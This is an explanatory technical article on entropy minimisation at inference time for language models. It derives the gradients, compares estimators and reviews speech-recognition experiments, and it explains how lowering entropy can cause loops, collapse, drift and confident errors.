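# Entropy minimisation at inference time for language models: how it lowers uncertainty and why it can end in repetition

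## Entropy, language models and adaptation without labels

Entropy minimisation at inference time is a family of methods for adjusting a language model while it is in use, without access to correct answers. These methods measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words, then change the model, or just its output scores, to shift probability towards the words that were already most likely. This raises accuracy on some models and tasks. On others, the model begins to repeat one phrase endlessly, gives every user the same reply, or puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

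Entropy minimisation is older than large language models and comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign one label to each input. Much of the trouble with applying it to text arises because a language model produces a sequence of words instead of a single label.

### From scores to text

A language model is a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it. The actual units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

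$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts a language model's logits into the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The next step, decoding, picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic and often repetitive text, while plain sampling picks odd tokens often enough to produce weird sentences. A common compromise is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from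 0.44 to 0.59, and "that" drops to 0.02. The distribution becomes more peaked, but the ranking of the tokens and the model itself stay the same.

### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy of three tokens with probability 1/3 each is log 3, or about 1.10. In a peaked distribution of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the first token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 and the other two 0.05 × 3.00 each, for a total of about 0.39. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero. In the "So long and thanks for" example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.21 to 0.93.

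The formula does not depend on which token is correct, so the entropy is still 0.39 if the 0.90 probability moves from a correct token to an incorrect one. Most of the ways entropy minimisation can fail follow from this.

Perplexity is easy to confuse with entropy because both involve logarithms of the same probabilities. But perplexity needs a particular text $w_1 \dots w_n$, and measures how improbable the model finds it:

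$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Under the peaked distribution above, a one-token text made of the favoured token has a perplexity of 1/0.90, or 1.11. A text made of one of the other tokens has a perplexity of 20. The entropy is 0.39 in both cases, since it averages over everything the model might have written and ignores what anyone did write.

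Perplexity and entropy provide different training signals. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) adapt a model by lowering the perplexity of the user's prompt, which trains it on text from outside the model. Entropy minimisation uses only the model's own predictions.

### Where the idea came from

In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, took up the case where a few training examples carry labels (the correct answers) and many more do not. They trained a classifier to maximise

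$$C(\theta) = L(\theta) - \lambda H(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $L$ rewards it for fitting the labelled examples, $H$ is the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. The reasoning goes like this. A classifier is least certain near the boundary between two classes. Penalising uncertainty therefore pushes the boundary away from the data and into a gap. That helps if the classes really do form separate clusters with a gap between them, and theory had already suggested that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap.

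Their experiments give this modest support. On artificial two-class problems with 50 to 200 labelled examples, the classifier trained with entropy minimisation had an average error of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained on the labelled examples alone. With every label known, the error was 10.4%. Grandvalet and Bengio then deliberately violated the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. The classifier still did about as well as with labels alone, because tuning on held-out labelled examples chose values of $\lambda$ near zero.

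Sixteen years later Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, did without the labels and so without that brake. They wanted to repair image classifiers that had met distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Bad weather or a degrading camera sensor is enough. The classifiers contained normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the signals inside the network, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. For each incoming batch of test images, Tent

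1. re-estimates the means and standard deviations from the batch itself,
2. predicts a label for each image,
3. takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower the average entropy of those predictions.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and everything else stays fixed. Since the update comes after the prediction, it affects only the next batch.

On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, Tent brought the error down to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from re-estimating the means and standard deviations alone. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark of small images, re-estimating these statistics cut the unadapted classifier's error from 67.2% to 42.6%. Lowering the entropy cut it further to 37.3%, which was roughly five points of the total reduction of about thirty.

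However, minimising entropy raised the error of a digit classifier trained on the MNIST dataset from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers. When Wang and colleagues used the entropy loss to update all the parameters, the result never outperformed the original model.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* later applied entropy minimisation to language models in three ways: fine-tuning on the model's own unlabelled outputs, reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward, and adjusting the logits at inference time without changing the parameters.

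### Why more confidence might mean fewer errors

Entropy minimisation assumes that a capable model is more often right when it is confident, meaning when one option has most of the probability. Wang and colleagues found that, for corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. For language models, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that confidence and accuracy correlate most strongly in the last few tokens of a response.

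But a correlation like that doesn't explain how an update could correct a wrong answer. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on adapting vision-language models, proves that an entropy-minimising gradient step acting directly on the logits of a single prediction widens the gap between the top option and every other. The answer stays the same and only becomes more probable. Wang and colleagues call this the trivial solution.

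Improvement is possible because many predictions share the same parameters. An update that sharpens many confident and mostly correct predictions also moves the uncertain ones, and some of those can switch to the right answer. There is some evidence that the changes carry over. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model on one set of corrupted images and tested it on another, the error still fell. But if the confident predictions are mostly wrong, the shared parameters spread the mistake. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZeroSiam* that the top class is frequently incorrect after a shift, so lower entropy does not guarantee lower error. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) accordingly recommend entropy signals for modest shifts and for models whose stated probabilities roughly match how often they are right.

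### How long an update lasts

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The usual reason for doing this is distribution shift, which for a language model might mean unfamiliar terminology or prompts in a style that was rare in training. Xu and colleagues give a second reason, which applies even without shift. Training minimises the average loss over a huge collection of texts, so the resulting parameters are a compromise, and different parameters may suit a given prompt better.

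Adaptation methods differ in how long they keep their parameter updates. Episodic adaptation takes a few gradient steps on one input, generates an answer, and then restores the original parameters, so a bad update affects only that answer. However, the training signal is noisy because a single prompt leaves nothing to average over, and the update can overfit to that prompt's peculiarities.

A method can instead adapt to a batch of inputs together. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, He and Tan (2023) call this batch adaptation when each batch's predictions are independent of the other batches, so here too the model starts afresh with each batch. Averaging over the batch makes the update more stable, but it also lets one user's input influence another user's answer.

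The third option is to adapt continuously to a stream of inputs without resetting the parameters, which is how Tent normally ran. Each batch is processed once and its effect on the parameters remains, so both useful and harmful changes can build up over thousands of inputs. Liang and colleagues also describe adapting to an entire test set in several passes before predicting anything, which a live service can't do because it would need inputs that haven't arrived yet.

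Tent states that entropy minimisation needs batches and can't be used on one data point at a time. Yet it also reports good results from adapting a model to a single street scene. The task was to label every pixel, so one image supplied many thousands of predictions. Similarly, a language model's answer to one prompt can yield hundreds of next-token distributions, all from the same parameters, so adapting the model to a single prompt could work.

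### Why text is harder than labels

The comparison with pixels only goes so far, because tokens depend on one another. After the model produces a token, the decoding program appends it to the context, and the next prediction starts from there. The probability of a whole output $y$ given a prompt $x$ is a product of such steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, see this dependence as the main obstacle to extending the method from classifiers to language models. One difficulty is the number of possible outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible outputs, so a program can compute the entropy exactly. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens, so a program has to estimate the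 entropy over whole texts from samples.

The other difficulty is feedback. Updating a language model changes the text it writes, and that text is the context for every later prediction, whereas updating an image classifier leaves the photograph unchanged. Making one token slightly more likely early in an answer can therefore change the rest of the answer, and can lead to a point where the most likely continuation is a copy of earlier text.

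### Four ways to fail

People often call any failure of an adapted model "collapse". We distinguish four kinds here, because they show up in different places and a check for one can miss the others.

A loop is repetition within one output, where the model keeps generating the same token, phrase or passage. For example, a model asked when the library opens might write "The library opens at nine, and at nine, and at nine, and at nine" until it reaches the length limit. Its answer to the next user may be normal.

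In collapse, entropy is very low and the output hardly depends on the input any more. For example, a support assistant might reply "Please restart your device and try again" to questions about a fault, an invoice and a job application. Each reply is fluent and does not repeat itself, so the collapse shows only when someone compares replies to different questions. For classifiers, *CAMA* shows an exact link with entropy. If every input in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the batch's average entropy, so an entropy of 0.1 puts that probability above 90%.

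Drift is a model's gradual movement away from its original behaviour over many updates, so a model that resets after every input does not drift. Suppose a translation service keeps its updates for a month in which most customers send contracts. By the end, it translates a birthday greeting into the formal language of a contract. No single update made a visible difference, and the change is clear only when the service's translations are compared with those from the unmodified model.

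Confident errors are the hardest to notice. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.55, Canberra 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05, an entropy of 0.85. After adaptation, it gives Sydney 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, which lowers the entropy to 0.11. This is a clear success by the measure the method optimises, but the answer is wrong. Someone who doesn't know that the capital is Canberra can't detect the error, because the answer is short and fluent, other questions still get other answers, and even the unmodified model would have picked Sydney under greedy decoding.

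## Writing the loss for text produced one token at a time

To minimise entropy, a program needs a loss, which is a number it can differentiate with respect to the model's parameters and reduce in small steps. For an image classifier, the loss is the entropy formula itself. A language model makes a new prediction at every position, so the obvious loss is the sum of the entropies along one output. This sum is easy to program, but its gradient is only part of the gradient of the model's entropy, and the missing part can reverse the direction of an update.

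### One token

Take a single next-token distribution first, and suppose the program can change its logits directly. Raising the logit $z_k$ makes token $k$ more probable and every other token less probable:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $i$ and $k$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Differentiating $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ with this rule gives

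$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k \sum_i p_i(\log p_i + 1)$$

The probabilities add up to 1 and $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is $-H$, so the sum on the right equals $1 - H$. The ones cancel:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\, p_k(\log p_k + H)$ to the logit of each token $k$. This amount is positive if $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$ and negative if it is below. *STARE* (2026) writes the same result in terms of surprisal, $-\log p_k$. Entropy is the average surprisal, so the step raises the logits of tokens that are less surprising than average and lowers those of more surprising tokens.

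For example, take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and the threshold $e^{-1.03}$ is 0.357. Only the first token is above it. One step of size 1 does the following:

| Probability before | $\log p + H$ | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.34 | +0.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
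| 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.12 | 0.17 |

The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.98.

The threshold determines which logits rise, but a token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. With probabilities of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14, the threshold is 0.370. The second token is just above it and its logit rises by 0.01, but its probability drops from 0.38 to 0.37 because the first token's logit rises by 0.13. The most probable token never falls below the threshold, since the average surprisal can't be lower than the smallest one.

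*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this gradient affects every class. In a language model, that means every token in the vocabulary. The factor $p_k$ makes the push on very rare tokens tiny, and the downward push is strongest on tokens with probability $e^{-(H+1)}$, which is 0.13 in the first example. A large enough step can therefore move a token of middling probability below a rarer one, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* proves, whereas lowering the temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

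The gradient is also zero when all the tokens are equally probable, because every surprisal then equals the average. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, because there is almost no entropy left to remove.

When the program updates parameters instead of logits, the chain rule multiplies each logit's gradient by the effect of the parameters on that logit. The parameters are shared, so sharpening one distribution changes others too.

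### Estimating the entropy of a whole output

The model also has an entropy over complete outputs. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every text the model could write in reply. A program can't enumerate them, so it samples a few outputs and estimates. The sequence-level estimator adds up the surprisals of the tokens that the model actually sampled:

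$$\hat h_{\text{seq}}(y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The token-level estimator adds up the entropies of the distributions they came from:

$$\hat h_{\text{tok}}(y) = \sum_t H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

We can compare them on a toy model that begins its reply with "Maybe" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Maybe" it picks one of four equally likely tokens and stops. After "No" it always writes a full stop. The entropy is 0.67 nats at the first position, 1.39 after "Maybe" and zero after "No".

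For a reply starting with "Maybe", the sequence-level estimate is $-\log(0.6 \times 0.25)$, or 1.90, and the token-level estimate is 0.67 + 1.39, or 2.06. For "No", they are 0.92 and 0.67. The two estimates differ for each reply, but their averages, weighted by the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, both equal the true entropy of 1.50.

Huang and colleagues prove that the two averages agree for any model whose entropy is finite. Once the text so far is fixed, the average surprise of the next token is, by definition, the entropy of the next-token distribution. Replacing one with the other at every position therefore leaves the overall average unchanged.

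*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* claims that the two estimators lead to different behaviour in training, with one producing low entropy over whole outputs and the other producing low entropy at each step. Both estimate the same quantity, so the difference must come from sampling noise or from how a program turns the estimate into a gradient.

### The exact gradient

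The quantity to minimise is an average over outputs, $H(\theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\hat h_{\text{tok}}(y)$. The parameters enter it twice. They determine the entropies along each output, and they also determine how often the model writes that output. Huang and colleagues apply the product rule, together with the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and get

$$\nabla H = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h_{\text{tok}}(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{policy-gradient term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat h_{\text{tok}}(y)\big]}_{\text{direct entropy term}}$$

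where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over outputs sampled from the model. The direct entropy term sharpens the distributions along each sampled text, exactly as in the single-token case. The policy-gradient term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the better ones more likely. Here the score is a cost, so outputs with high entropy become less likely and outputs with low entropy more likely.

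In the toy model, the two terms move the logit of "Maybe" in opposite directions. "Maybe" has a probability of 0.6, above the first position's threshold of 0.51, so the direct term raises its logit by 0.10 for a step of size 1. The policy-gradient term lowers it by 0.33 because "Maybe" leads to an uncertain continuation and "No" to a certain one. The logit of "No" moves by the same amounts in the other direction. The probability of "Maybe" rises from 0.60 to 0.65 with the direct term alone, but falls to 0.48 with the exact gradient.

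So the exact gradient shifts the model towards openings that make the rest of the text predictable. The predictable text might be a confident, well-supported answer, but it might also be a loop, because repeated text is extremely predictable.

If the program uses the sequence-level estimator, the direct term vanishes. The gradient of $\hat h_{\text{seq}}(y)$ is $-\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$, and its average is

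$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = -\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

The policy-gradient term is then the whole gradient.

### What the common versions leave out

Teacher forcing takes a text the model has written, usually by greedy decoding, treats it as fixed, and minimises the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. *SLM-TTA* (2025), which adapts language models that take speech as input, follows this approach. It decodes an output, keeps the distribution at every step, and computes the loss from those distributions. Teacher forcing keeps the direct entropy term but drops the policy-gradient term, so the update doesn't account for how a different first word would have changed the later distributions.

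The reinforcement-learning version in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* that penalises token-level entropy does the reverse, keeping the policy-gradient term and dropping the direct one. In the toy model, it would still shift probability from "Maybe" to "No", but by more than the exact gradient does. The entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, so the choice of the final token changes none of the entropies in the sum. On average, the method therefore doesn't change the probabilities for that token, except through parameters shared with earlier positions.

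| Loss | Policy-gradient term | Direct entropy term | Exact on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | dropped | kept | no |
| Reinforcement learning, token-level cost | kept | dropped | no |
| Reinforcement learning, sequence-level cost | kept | averages to zero | yes |
| Both terms, token-level | kept | kept | yes |

"Exact" here means that the gradient is exact for the entropy. It is no better than the partial gradients at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a method that uses a partial gradient can still raise accuracy.

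This mistake is easy to make because automatic differentiation will differentiate whatever estimate it is given. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the same error in several open-source projects, in code meant to keep a trained model close to its original. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and programs also estimate it from sampled outputs. Differentiating the simplest estimate gives a gradient that averages to zero. When Tang and Munos tried this in a small experiment, the divergence they were trying to minimise went up, probably because the updates were pure noise.

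The equivalent error for entropy is to sample a text, use $-\log p(y \mid x)$ as the loss and differentiate. Each update makes the sampled text more likely, but over many samples the updates cancel. If the text comes from greedy decoding instead, the updates don't cancel, but they train the model on its own greedy output instead of minimising entropy.

### From the formula to a program

Huang and colleagues implement the exact token-level version roughly as follows:

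1. Sample $G$ outputs for the same prompt from the current model.
2. For each output, compute its log-probability and the sum of its next-token entropies.
3. Subtract from each sum the average of the other outputs' sums. Call the result $A_i$, and treat it as a constant when differentiating.
4. Minimise the total of $A_i \log p(y^i \mid x) + \hat h_{\text{tok}}(y^i)$ over all the outputs, divided by the total number of tokens in them.
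5. Update the parameters, throw the outputs away and sample new ones for the next step.

The subtraction in step 3 is a baseline, a standard way to reduce noise. Without it, every sampled output has positive entropy, so the policy-gradient term pushes down its probability. These pushes balance out correctly over very many samples but not over a handful. With the baseline, outputs with less entropy than the others become more likely and those with more become less likely, even within a small group.

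Tang and Munos describe another way to reduce noise, again for the KL divergence. A token can't influence anything before it, so its weight can leave out the terms from earlier positions, which make up almost half of the total. By the same reasoning, the policy-gradient weight for a token's entropy loss can be the sum of the entropies at later positions only.

All of this assumes that the outputs come from the distribution in the formula. Text-generation software often samples only from the most probable tokens, or at a temperature below 1, while the loss uses the model's full probabilities. Adding a constant to every output's score should make no difference on average, which is why subtracting a baseline is allowed. But in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), Wang, Steeves and Liu show that under truncated sampling, adding a positive constant lowers the model's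 entropy and adding a negative one raises it.

They tested this in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On a 2-billion-parameter model, changing the constant changed whether entropy rose or fell under truncated sampling, but the effect disappeared under exact sampling. The fix is to rescale the probabilities in the loss to cover only the tokens the sampler could have picked. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on held-out problems by 8.8 points after ten steps, compared with leaving the mismatch in place. For entropy minimisation, the simplest precaution is to sample at temperature 1 with no truncation, even if the final answer will be sampled with other settings.

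### Tests on speech recognition

Huang and colleagues tested the exact gradient on Whisper, a speech-recognition model that writes its transcript one token at a time. For each recording, they took ten update steps, sampling 16 transcripts per step and changing only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. They then produced the final transcript by greedy decoding and restored the original parameters before the next recording. They chose the learning rate and other settings on a separate speech collection and kept them fixed.

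Their measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The test recordings were English speech with ten kinds of added noise, English with six foreign accents, and speech in seven other languages. The average word error rates were:

| Method | Noise | Accents | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.53% | 19.35% | 24.58% |
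| Teacher forcing | 21.91% | 18.77% | 24.08% |
| Exact, sequence-level | 21.34% | 17.68% | 24.17% |
| Exact, token-level | 20.77% | 17.05% | 24.07% |
| Token-level with beam search | 19.15% | 16.21% | 22.63% |

On noisy speech, the exact token-level gradient reduced error by 1.76 points, nearly three times as much as teacher forcing. Teacher forcing raised the error on Spanish-accented English from 18.31% to 19.47%, while the exact gradient lowered it to 17.57%. On the other languages, the two methods had almost the same error, 24.07% and 24.08%. Huang and colleagues suggest that there was less distribution shift to correct in those languages.

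The sequence-level version is just as exact in theory but did worse than the token-level one on all three averages. Their explanation is that transcription errors mostly affect single tokens, so using the whole distribution at each position helps more than using only the probability of the chosen token.

The last row needs more care. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, extends all of them and again keeps the best. Using its 16 best transcripts in place of random samples breaks the assumption behind the exact gradient, yet it gave the lowest errors. Some of that might be due to beam search finding better transcripts in the first place, so Huang and colleagues also ran it on the unadapted model, for two randomly chosen groups from each dataset:

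| Recordings | Greedy decoding, no adaptation | Beam search, no adaptation | Exact token-level, random samples | Token-level with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 27.37% | 24.72% | 24.95% | 23.16% |
| Typing noise | 17.77% | 16.17% | 16.10% | 14.86% |
| Korean accent | 14.56% | 13.50% | 12.45% | 11.86% |
| Spanish accent | 18.31% | 17.03% | 17.57% | 15.19% |
| Italian | 32.86% | 31.83% | 31.92% | 30.59% |
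| Polish | 25.31% | 22.08% | 24.84% | 23.20% |

Beam search without any adaptation beat the exact gradient with random samples in four of the six groups. Adapting on beam-search transcripts improved on plain beam search everywhere except Polish. Adaptation therefore helps, but a better decoding method could probably achieve much of the drop from 22.53% to 19.15% without changing the parameters. Judging a result like this requires a comparison with better decoding alone.

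Huang and colleagues also tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples on three of the groups. With several samples, the policy-gradient term alone did better than the direct entropy term alone, and the two together usually did best. With a single sample, the policy-gradient term became unstable, and both losses containing it did worse than the direct term. The single-sample runs had no baseline, because a baseline needs other outputs to compare with. The direct term performed about the same at every sample size. If there is only time to generate one output, teacher forcing is the better choice, despite its incomplete gradient.

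Sampling can also slow down the whole batch, because random transcripts are sometimes much longer than they should be. With 16 outputs per step, using beam search instead cut the running time by almost 35%. On the recordings with Gaussian noise, results kept improving with more steps, up to the maximum tested, 20. Larger models improved too. On the same recordings, the exact token-level version lowered the largest Whisper model's error from 8.54% to 7.86%.

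One of their examples is a recording of someone saying "a quarter past 10 half past". The unadapted model counted upwards and then got stuck repeating the number 5. After adaptation with beam search, the transcript was correct. This shows that entropy minimisation can end a loop as well as start one, although it is a single example chosen to illustrate what the method can fix.

Entropy minimisation may also work less well for open-ended text than for speech recognition. A recording largely determines which words belong in the transcript and roughly how many there are. If the model drifts towards some other predictable text, the audio still lowers that text's probability at every token. A request for an essay or a proof has many acceptable answers of very different lengths, so the prompt constrains the output much less.

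### Summing or averaging

When outputs differ in length, it matters whether the loss uses the sum of an output's token entropies or their average. Suppose a model writes a 50-token answer with an entropy of 0.8 nats at each token. In another sample, it writes the same answer and then repeats itself for 500 more tokens, at 0.02 nats each. The repetition raises the sum from 40 to 50 nats but lowers the average from 0.8 to about 0.09 nats per token.

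| Output | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Answer, then loop | 550 | 50 | 0.09 |
| First half of the answer | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Loop from the start | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |

Averaging makes the looping output's loss almost nine times lower than the plain answer's, because hundreds of nearly certain tokens dilute the uncertain ones. If these two outputs were the samples in a policy-gradient update, averaging would make the loop more likely. Summing would make it less likely, since the loop adds 10 nats to the total. But summing favours short outputs, because every extra token adds to the loss, so an answer that breaks off halfway scores better than a complete one.

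Summing also does not rule out loops. It penalises a loop that follows an answer, but a loop that replaces the answer has the lowest sum in the table, at 10 nats for 500 tokens compared with 40 nats for the real answer.

The sum estimates the entropy of whole outputs. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who use a related entropy measure to train reasoning models in *The Illusion of Diversity*, note that dividing by the length of each response defines a different objective. Huang and colleagues score each output by its summed entropy and divide the final loss by the total number of tokens in all the samples, so every output has the same divisor and the ranking doesn't change. With teacher forcing on a single text, the choice between summing and dividing by length hardly matters, because the length is fixed and dividing by it only changes the size of the step.

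Both biases show up in practice. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with several rewards based on its own confidence. One reward multiplied the token probabilities, which ranks outputs in the same order as summing their surprisals, and with it the answers became too short. Two others averaged over tokens, one using entropies and one using log-probabilities, and with these the model padded its answers with repetitive text.

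He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably cure the shortness. Judging by their own results, it would cause padding instead, since that average is one of the two rewards that led to padding. These were long training runs over thousands of problems, so they show the eventual effect of optimising each score, but not how soon that effect would appear in a few steps on one prompt.

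The outcome also depends on the training configuration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on programming problems with a reward based on the entropy of whole outputs. In one configuration, the model collapsed into degenerate outputs that ran to the maximum length. In another, which made three passes over each batch of samples, the outputs shrank to 1,340 tokens. Accuracy in that configuration peaked at 15.0% after 20 steps, then fell to 13.2% by step 103.

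## How falling entropy turns into repetition

Entropy minimisation can lead to repetition because language models already tend to repeat themselves and, during adaptation, usually learn from text they have just written. Low entropy alone isn't enough, since a model can recite a poem with almost no entropy and never repeat a line.

### The trivial minimum

Entropy reaches its minimum of zero when one token has all the probability. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would reach this minimum, but so would a model that gave "the" a probability of 1 at every position, regardless of the prompt. The second solution is the trivial minimum, where an image classifier gives every photograph the same label and a language model repeats the same token until it reaches the length limit.

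The bound that *CAMA* gives for a whole batch rests on one for a single distribution. The top token's surprisal can't exceed the average, so $H \geq -\log p_{\max}$, or

$$p_{\max} \geq e^{-H}$$

An entropy of 1 nat guarantees the top token a probability of at least 0.37, and at 0.01 nats the guarantee is 0.99.

Over a whole text, these guarantees multiply. If every position in a 100-token greedy answer has an entropy of 0.01 nats, sampling will reproduce that answer word for word with a probability of at least $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. At such low entropy, sampling does little to prevent the repetitive text that greedy decoding tends to produce.

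*CAMA* proves that a descent step on the logits widens the top token's lead. The step changes each logit in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k + H)$. Both factors are largest for the top token, and by the bound above, its second factor isn't negative. If a less probable token's second factor is zero or negative, its logit doesn't rise. If that factor is positive, both of the token's factors are still smaller than the top token's. In either case, the top token's logit gains the most.

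This proof covers one distribution with freely adjustable logits. It doesn't imply repetition, since the most probable tokens at successive positions may form a good sentence.

A model with zero entropy that reads a fixed number of recent tokens will eventually loop unless it stops first. It always continues the same context in the same way, and there are only finitely many contexts of that length, so some context must recur, and everything after it then repeats. But the number of possible contexts is enormous, even for a model that reads only the last ten tokens, so this doesn't explain why real loops start within a few sentences.

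Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues link entropy to repetition more quantitatively in *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*. For a random source with unchanging statistics, the average wait before a passage recurs is one divided by its probability, by Kac's lemma. A typical passage of $n$ tokens has probability about $2^{-nH}$, with $H$ in bits per token (a bit is 0.69 nats), so the wait is about $2^{nH}$ tokens. For a ten-token passage, that is about a million tokens at 2 bits per token, but only 32 at half a bit. They offer this as motivation, not as a derivation for language models, whose statistics change with every token.

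### One set of weights for many contexts

When a program adapts a model's weights instead of its logits, the top token can change, because one weight affects many predictions. Suppose a model answers two questions with "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The program can change only one number, $b$, which it adds to the logit of "yes" for both.

On its own, the second question would push $b$ down and settle on "no". But the first question pushes $b$ up about twice as hard, so $b$ rises:

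| $b$ | "Yes", first question | "Yes", second question | Total entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The second answer flips to "yes" when $b$ passes 0.41, and after that both questions push $b$ in the same direction. The loss falls throughout, and the model ends up answering "yes" to everything. A real model has many weights that distinguish between contexts, so this example shows only what can happen when contexts share a parameter.

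Training on a single prompt usually leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. After 100 passes over each problem, the greedy answer had changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

Collapse is more likely when the model already ranks the same output first for many inputs. *CAMA* describes how this happens in models that match images to text. Corrupting the photographs makes the model's internal representations of them more alike, so it ranks the same class first for most of them, and entropy minimisation then pushes that class's probability towards 1. Repeated text may have a similar effect in language models. The context ends in the same words at each repetition, so an update that makes the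 model more confident about the next word at one repetition probably does so at the others too. This is an inference, because the *CAMA* experiments used only image classification.

### Loops in unadapted models

Language models produced repetitive text long before anyone tried to adapt them by lowering entropy. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to what they called neural text degeneration. They showed that beam search and low-temperature sampling can yield generic, repetitive text, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues recount in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025).

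*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence had occurred in the context, the more likely the model was to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable at the start, and their probability levelled off at a high value after a few repetitions. If this carries over to adapted models, entropy minimisation would make repetition more likely, because it raises the probability of already probable sentences before any of them has been repeated.

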